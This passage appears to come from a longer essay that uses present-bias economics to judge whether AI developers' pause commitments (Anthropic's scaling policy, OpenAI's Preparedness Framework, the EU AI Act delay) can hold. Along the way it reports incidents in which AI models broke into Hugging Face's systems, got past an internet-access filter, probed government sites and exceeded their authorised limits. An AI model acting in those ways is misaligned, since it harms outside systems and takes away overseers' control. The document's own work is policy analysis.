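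The new policy adds an argument about collective action. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, similarly doubted in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would have any credibility on risk if it stopped training advanced models while others continued.

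If Anthropic is right, a pause by one company might not be worthwhile even to someone with no present bias, and could increase the expected losses.

Transformer reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy. He thought the old commitments pressured Anthropic to understate its models' abilities in internal risk assessments, for little safety benefit. A vague trigger makes it easier to give in to that pressure, though Karnofsky did not claim that Anthropic had done so.

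In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts that the company's reasoning makes sense on its own terms, but he thinks it should have said it "will not" commit to some measures alone, rather than that it "cannot". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The policy rewrite appeared during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models, though an unnamed source cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated.

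### What remains of the promise

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

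Each duty depends on evidence about work that rivals may keep secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information. When the evidence is missing, neither duty clearly applies, so in practice the default is to continue. However, if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve its risk report.

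### Did Anthropic misjudge itself?

Anthropic's record fits the competitive pressure explanation well. The company recommends that outside bodies decide whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for safety, and a developer that wanted to pause but feared its rivals would probably ask for something like this. But a company gives up little by supporting a strict rule that no government is close to adopting.

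Anthropic's conduct also fits deliberate flexibility, since the company had warned that it might revise the policy, and new information, since the tests proved less informative than it had expected. Insincerity is harder to rule out, but a company that never meant to comply would have had less reason to put so much effort into ASL-3.

Anthropic dropped its promise before it had to pause, which doesn't fit the simplest account of partial naivete. A present-biased official has no reason to repeal a pause before its burdens become immediate. Anthropic wrote that it feared pausing while less careful developers continued, that this situation had not yet arisen, and that it wanted to change the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

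A more complicated version could still be true. Some of the costs had already begun, including the pressure on risk assessments that Karnofsky described. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had also written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, though that threshold required a written safety case, not a pause. A partially naive author might realise, as the test approached, that she was going to break her promise. If she couldn't strengthen it, she would do better to withdraw it early than to break it later and face the full exit cost.

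### OpenAI's rule for halting development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

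A group of OpenAI staff judges whether a model has reached a threshold, using test results and what the Framework calls "holistic judgment". The company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, with oversight from a committee of the board, and neither decision requires the agreement of anyone outside the company.

The halt could also be short, because it lasts until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and the company could do that by writing a standard. Separately, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

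OpenAI also writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

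These conditions make the clause much tighter than an exemption that applies whenever a rival is training something, but they cover only adjustments made because of a rival. OpenAI can also rewrite the whole Framework, which it calls a living document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun doing so by August 2026. If a rewrite is easier than meeting the conditions, the conditions do little to make the commitment harder to escape.

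OpenAI openly described most of this flexibility in 2025, which suggests that it was deliberate. But a naive author could have written the same clauses, expecting to use them only for good reasons.

### Pauses that nobody could enforce

OpenAI's main test came in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case before letting it resume.

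OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company reported great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring system alone uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The company admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

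It is debatable whether the Framework required any of these pauses. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then its next major model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which made the rule on halting development relevant. OpenAI presented its response as an application of the Framework, like its preparations in 2025 for models with advanced biological abilities. But the first stoppage came before that finding, and the two-week pause wasn't limited to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the training pauses also affected later versions. So at least some of the pausing seems to have been voluntary.

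OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections. Only 27 days had passed since it first said that Astra might be Critical. The speed doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was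 confident that it had additional safeguards. This pause has no fixed end, but OpenAI again decides when that condition is met.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). The decision delays revenue, but customers may not want a product that exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest could both explain it.

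Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had dropped its general duty to pause about six months earlier.

These cases are evidence against the idea that developers stop only when a strong rule forces them to. But they are a poor test of present bias because the harm was already happening. In the earlier example, the pause prevents 150 in losses. Suppose 60 of those losses would occur immediately. With β = 0.5, the official values the pause's benefits at 60 + (0.5 × 90) = 105, which is more than its cost of 100, so she keeps the pause even with no exit cost.

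A break-in at another company causes the developer immediate losses, including damage to its reputation and possible legal trouble, while a laboratory test suggesting that a disaster could happen in several years does not. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence of how developers respond to accidents than of how they would respond to a warning.

### An accord and a postponed law

Two government measures from 2026 are weaker evidence because neither is a pause mechanism.

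On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. The reported terms include no condition that would stop training or release, so a company could comply fully without ever pausing.

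Signatories can leave the accord with little consequence beyond embarrassment. They may have thought embarrassment would be enough to deter them, wanted to keep their freedom, or been unable to agree on anything stronger. None of them seems to have published a forecast of how well they would comply, and the accord is too new to judge their conduct.

The European Union's AI Act is a law with penalties, so it is harder to escape than any of the company policies. When the EU passed it in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into certain regulated products were due a year later. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026,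 six days before the first of these duties had been due to begin.

These duties require companies that want to sell certain AI systems to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. They don't stop anyone from developing AI, but their postponement shows how a distant start date can weaken even a statute. Legislators accepted the duties when they were two years away and postponed them just before they were due to apply.

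Present bias would produce that pattern, but so would optimism about how long preparation takes. The European Commission, which proposed the delay, argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. If so, the EU may have made the same mistake as the students who underestimated how busy they would be. A second postponement, after the standards were ready, would be stronger evidence of procrastination.

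### Did anyone predict their own compliance?

None of these companies or governments seems to have published the probability that it would pause if its trigger were met, though there are a few rougher forecasts.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and that it had hoped governments would see the danger by then and help. If that is what it thought in 2023, the company foresaw much of the difficulty and was wrong mainly about what others would do. But it wrote this after changing the policy, when it had a reason to remember its earlier expectations that way. A private forecast from 2023 would be much better evidence.

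In April 2025, OpenAI made a forecast that is easier to check. It expected to update the Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. More than 16 months later, it classified Astra as Critical. It was still working on the revision two weeks before that decision, and no new version seems to have appeared in time. Revising the rules takes effort now and brings benefits later, so this delay looks like procrastination. It is equally possible that Astra's abilities arrived sooner than OpenAI expected, or that the company thought the existing text was good enough for now.

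In its newer policy, Anthropic shows some awareness of temptation. It writes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it uses public goals to keep that work on track. It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. We would expect this from someone who foresees at least some present bias and thinks embarrassment will be enough to overcome it. By April 2026 Anthropic had met the goal of launching ambitious security research projects and had completed an internal report on data retention, neither of which required it to stop training a model.

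## How can a commitment be made strong enough when its authors misjudge themselves?

Someone who underestimates her present bias can't fix a weak commitment by thinking harder about the penalty, because she will use the same mistaken forecast. Somebody else can limit her choice of penalties or choose the terms for her. She can also look for a plan that needs less restraint, so her mistake matters less. Economists have tried all of these with savers and borrowers, with mixed results.

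### A minimum penalty

One remedy is to forbid penalties below a certain size. John proves that such a minimum helps a partially naive saver only if it is large enough to make her save or if it deters her from signing. Otherwise she still defaults and pays a larger penalty.

The saver with β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.75, for example, thinks a penalty of 0.065 will be enough, but she needs 0.212.

| Minimum penalty | What she does | Average gain or loss |
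|---|---|---|
| None | Sets 0.065 and defaults | −0.065 |
| 0.15 | Accepts 0.15 and defaults | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | Accepts 0.25 and saves unless she loses her income | +0.137 |

For a sophisticated saver with the same bias, the minimum of 0.25 would lower the average gain only slightly, from 0.141 to 0.137.

A minimum penalty does more damage when people often have a good reason to quit. Suppose the chance of losing a period's income is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The saver with β = 0.45 and β̂ = 0.6 then signs a contract with a penalty of 0.236 and ends up paying it. A minimum of 0.35 would protect her, because she would find the contract too risky and decline it. But it would also deter a sophisticated saver with β = 0.6, who needs a penalty of only 0.236 and would have gained 0.027 on average.

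A minimum also doesn't help people who don't think they need a commitment, and in John's first example these include savers with average foresight. John warns that offering only high penalties would deter both people who need high penalties but don't realise it and people who need only small ones.

### Imposing the terms

People who would turn down a commitment can still benefit from having it imposed on them. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, a study of about 4,500 customers at six branches of a pawn lender in Mexico City. Under a typical contract, a customer hands over gold and borrows 70% of its value for three months, at 7% interest a month. She can repay at any time, but if she still owes anything at the end, she loses the gold and what she has already paid. Customers put their chance of getting their gold back at 92%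 on average, yet 44% of standard loans ended in default.

Some customers, chosen at random, got the standard contract. Others had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on any late instalment. A third group could choose between the two. Compulsory instalments lowered the default rate by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%, and the cost of borrowing by 19%. But only 11% of the customers who had a choice picked instalments.

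This design also shows how instalments affected people who would have refused them. These people made up 89% of customers, and the compulsory group and the group with a choice differ only in how they repaid, so any difference in average cost must come from them. Dividing that difference by 0.89 gives their average saving, which was 192 pesos, or 6.8% of the loan. DiTraglia and colleagues found no evidence that the customers who chose instalments saved the most from them. When they estimated the effect for customers with different characteristics, instalments raised costs for only about 1% of customers.

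Impatience doesn't seem to explain the refusals, since a customer would have needed a discount rate above 1,000% to prefer the standard contract. Neither measured present bias nor measured overconfidence predicted who chose instalments, so the experiment doesn't show that the refusals or the gains were related to β̂. DiTraglia and colleagues lean towards overconfidence as the explanation, because people who feel sure of repaying see no use for a device that prevents default. But they say they can't settle the matter and acknowledge that their measure of present bias has limitations.

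The late fee was also very weak, because the lender could collect it only from customers who eventually repaid. Those who gave up lost nothing extra. In John's model, a penalty like that would achieve nothing. DiTraglia and colleagues suggest that a small fee may instead help people remember a payment or give them a target. If so, some people who seem to need a larger penalty may need only a schedule.

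Whoever imposes the terms also needs a reason to do so. A pawn lender earns about 43% of the loan when a customer defaults and 22.5% when she repays on the last day. DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that instalments lowered the lender's profit per customer by 12% to 19%. No pawnshop in the city offered instalments outside the experiment. AI developers similarly have little commercial reason to impose an effective pause on themselves.

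Governments can impose terms against the wishes of business, as Germany and Australia do with compulsory pension saving. John doubts that this is usually the best policy, because the government would need to know a lot about people's preferences and forecast their behaviour better than they do. It would also need to know which mistake people were making. If savers overestimated their future income, for instance, a cap on instalment size might help them more than a larger penalty.

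### Making continuation the default

A plan can also hold people without a penalty if it continues until they act to stop it. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey at a large American employer in which 68% of employees thought they were saving too little. While 24% planned to save more soon, only 3% did. The same inertia could keep people from quitting a plan once they are in it.

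In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) describe a plan in which employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement savings and could leave whenever they liked. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and 80% of members were still in it after four pay rises. Members' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

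A plan with such an easy exit might still hold a present-biased person. Suppose that each month's contribution costs her 4 and will be worth 5 in retirement, and that she has β = 0.6. On payday she counts the 5 as 3, so skipping the contribution is worth 1 to her. She keeps saving if leaving the plan is more trouble than that. If she had to contribute a whole year's savings at once, skipping would be worth 12, and a tedious form probably wouldn't stop her. Saving out of pay rises makes the sacrifice easier still, because her take-home pay doesn't have to fall.

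Later evidence is less encouraging. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American retirement plans, some of which raised people's contributions automatically unless they opted out. Only 40% of the people with this default accepted the increase on the first date it was due. Unlike the members of Save More Tomorrow, they hadn't asked for the increase, which may be why fewer of them accepted it. In the long run, automatic increases raised saving by only 0.3% of income.

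A default that keeps people contributing every month doesn't stop them from withdrawing their savings later. At four large employers, first-year data suggested that automatic enrollment raised saving by 2.2% of pay. Beshears and colleagues report that the estimate falls to 1.8% with five years of data, because people who weren't enrolled automatically partly catch up. It falls to 1.5% after allowing for employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early, and to 0.6% after allowing for the savings they withdraw when they change jobs. Some of them may need the money then, so the withdrawals aren't necessarily mistakes.

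A default can also hold people at too low a level. One employer first enrolled new staff at 3% of pay, then enrolled later hires at 6%. After 15 to 24 months, 49% of those who started at 6% were contributing 6%, compared with 24% of those who started at 3%. Similarly, a short automatic pause might become the normal one, even if its authors would have accepted a longer one.

### Looser terms

People may also put less into a strict commitment than into a loose one. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) compared two savings schemes for children of about 12 to 14 in Uganda. They randomly assigned 136 primary schools to one of the schemes or to a comparison group. In both schemes, pupils put money in a locked box at school and couldn't withdraw it until the end of the term, when they could spend it at a small market selling school supplies. Pupils in the strict scheme got their savings back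 as a voucher that was good only at that market, while those in the loose scheme got cash.

In the second year, pupils in the cash schools deposited about 2,900 to 3,600 Ugandan shillings each, compared with about 1,300 to 1,500 in the voucher schools. Karlan and Linden suggest that families wanted to be able to use the money in an emergency. Families may also have doubted that the market would sell good supplies at fair prices, although the gap in deposits persisted after they had seen how the market worked.

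Larger deposits alone didn't improve the pupils' education. Half the schools in each scheme also held a workshop for parents on supporting their children's schooling. Test scores rose by 0.1 standard deviations, but only in the schools that combined cash with the workshop. Pupils there also had more notebooks and other supplies. The evidence for higher scores is weaker after adjusting for the number of outcomes Karlan and Linden tested. Pupils in the schemes also reported saving less outside school, so some of the deposits may have been money they would have saved anyway.

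Karlan and Linden note that stricter accounts have done better in some American studies, and they caution against general claims about strict and loose commitments. Even their loose account locked up the money for a whole term and relaxed only the rule about how pupils could spend it.

A pause on AI could be loose in the same way. It might stop developers from training larger models but let them keep selling existing ones and doing safety research. In the earlier example, pausing causes the official an immediate loss of 100 and prevents later losses of 150, which she counts as 75 because her β is 0.5. If the looser terms reduced the immediate loss to 80 without making the pause less useful, the required exit cost would fall from 25 to 5. But a developer might describe the training of a larger model as safety research.

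### A pause that is slow to leave

In the same example, the author with β̂ = 0.6 sets an exit cost of 10. If the law required at least 20, she would accept it, but the pause would still fail, and the exit cost incurred would be twice as large. A minimum of 30 would make the pause hold.

To set that minimum, legislators would have to estimate the official's β. Suppose they know only that she expects a β of 0.83. If she foresees a third of her bias, as gym members did, the required exit cost is roughly 25. If she foresees 24%, the most that people doing transcription tasks foresaw, it is roughly 55. If she foresees 88%, as one group of payday borrowers did, she needs no exit cost at all.

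A notice period could avoid the need for this estimate. Suppose a pause costs 10 a month, and each month of it prevents later losses of 15. The official gives future savings and losses half weight, and she can end the pause at any time, but only with three months' notice. If she could lift it today, she would, because she would save 10 at once and count the later losses as only 7.5. With the notice period, the saving also comes later, so she counts it as 5 and leaves the pause in place.

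In the β-δ model, a notice period works for any β if it is long enough that the saving no longer feels immediate. For a similar reason, John arranged to collect clients' first deposits a week after they signed, so that the temptation to spend the money wouldn't affect their choice of contract. But a notice period doesn't help if the official can abolish it overnight, as a company could if it can rewrite its whole policy at one board meeting.

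The pause also has to continue unless somebody ends it, so that the official never has to renew it. But inertia alone probably won't be enough. The effort of filling in a form is significant compared with a month's pension contribution, but negligible for a developer with billions of dollars at stake. A pause that only a legislature can lift is better protected, because its supporters can delay or block the vote.

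### Letting someone else decide

Another safeguard is to give the decision to someone who feels less of the immediate cost, such as a regulator, who doesn't lose sales when a developer stops work. Even if her β is also 0.5, she counts the losses the pause prevents as 75. If she feels only 60 of the immediate cost of 100, she will keep the pause without any exit cost.

A regulator who feels too little of the cost may keep a pause that should end. Suppose new evidence shows that the pause would prevent losses of only 60, less than its cost of 100. A regulator who feels only 20 of that cost and counts the benefit as 30 still refuses to lift it. She also needs protection from the people she restrains. If the developer can easily replace her with someone more agreeable, the exit cost is only the effort of replacing her.

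In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. How strongly they would bind a company depends on their powers. Evaluators who can only report what they see make it harder for the company to ignore a trigger quietly and more embarrassing for it to break a promise. Requiring their agreement to end a halt would go further, because the company could no longer escape it alone.

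### Requiring proof of safety

A rule can also change what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Under an ordinary trigger, work continues until someone shows that the model is dangerous. A rule could instead stop work until the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) discusses applying safety cases to training.

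The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When it is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests, an ordinary trigger lets the work continue, while a rule requiring a safety case stops it. The safety-case rule makes it harder for a reluctant official to escape the commitment by calling the evidence inconclusive.

But she could still accept a poor safety case. If the developer judges its own case, it will be tempted to approve a weak argument rather than to deny that the trigger has been met. Requiring proof therefore works best when someone outside the company assesses it. The requirement will also cause more unnecessary pauses, because some models that nobody can prove safe would have done no harm.

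### The case against tighter binding

The stakes determine whether it is worth risking an unnecessary pause. If a pause costs 100 and would prevent losses of 150 if the danger is real, it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is at least two in three. If it would prevent losses of 1,000, a chance of one in ten is enough. People who disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be will therefore disagree about how much evidence to require before pausing, even if none of them has present bias.

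A high exit cost also makes it harder to end a pause that was triggered by mistake. The statute in the earlier example, with an exit cost of 40, is worth having unless more than about 56% of alarms are false. If the exit cost is 80, that limit falls to about 38%. If it is above 100, the official will keep a useless pause rather than end it. A notice period has a similar drawback, since after a false alarm everyone has to wait for it to run out.

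One way to reduce this drawback is to allow exit without penalty in circumstances that someone else can check. John's savings contracts let clients close their accounts without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move out of the area or a natural disaster. No client used this clause, even though many had emergencies and 63 defaulted, so it didn't become an easy way out. But it also gave clients little help. When a tropical storm struck, the local authorities didn't class it as a natural disaster, so the clause didn't apply. A pause could have a similar clause for false alarms, but its authors would have to decide in advance what counts as a false alarm.

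Strict terms may also prevent a rule from being adopted. Suppose a strict rule would hold and gain 50, but has only a 20% chance of passing. Its expected value is 10. A weaker rule has a 60% chance of passing and would hold half the time, gaining 50 when it holds and losing 10 when it fails. Its expected value is 12, so it is the better proposal. But if its authors have misjudged themselves and it would never hold, its expected value is −6, and a higher chance of passing would increase the expected loss.

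Finally, a commitment can do well on average and still fail most of the people who accept it, as John's savings contract did. The 63 defaulters lost a total of 11,370 pesos, which is 223 pesos for each of the 51 clients who succeeded, or about 8% of their average savings goal. If reaching the goal was worth more than 223 pesos to each of them, they could have compensated the defaulters and still come out ahead, although nobody asked them to. A government with a single pause rule can't offset a failure with other people's successes.
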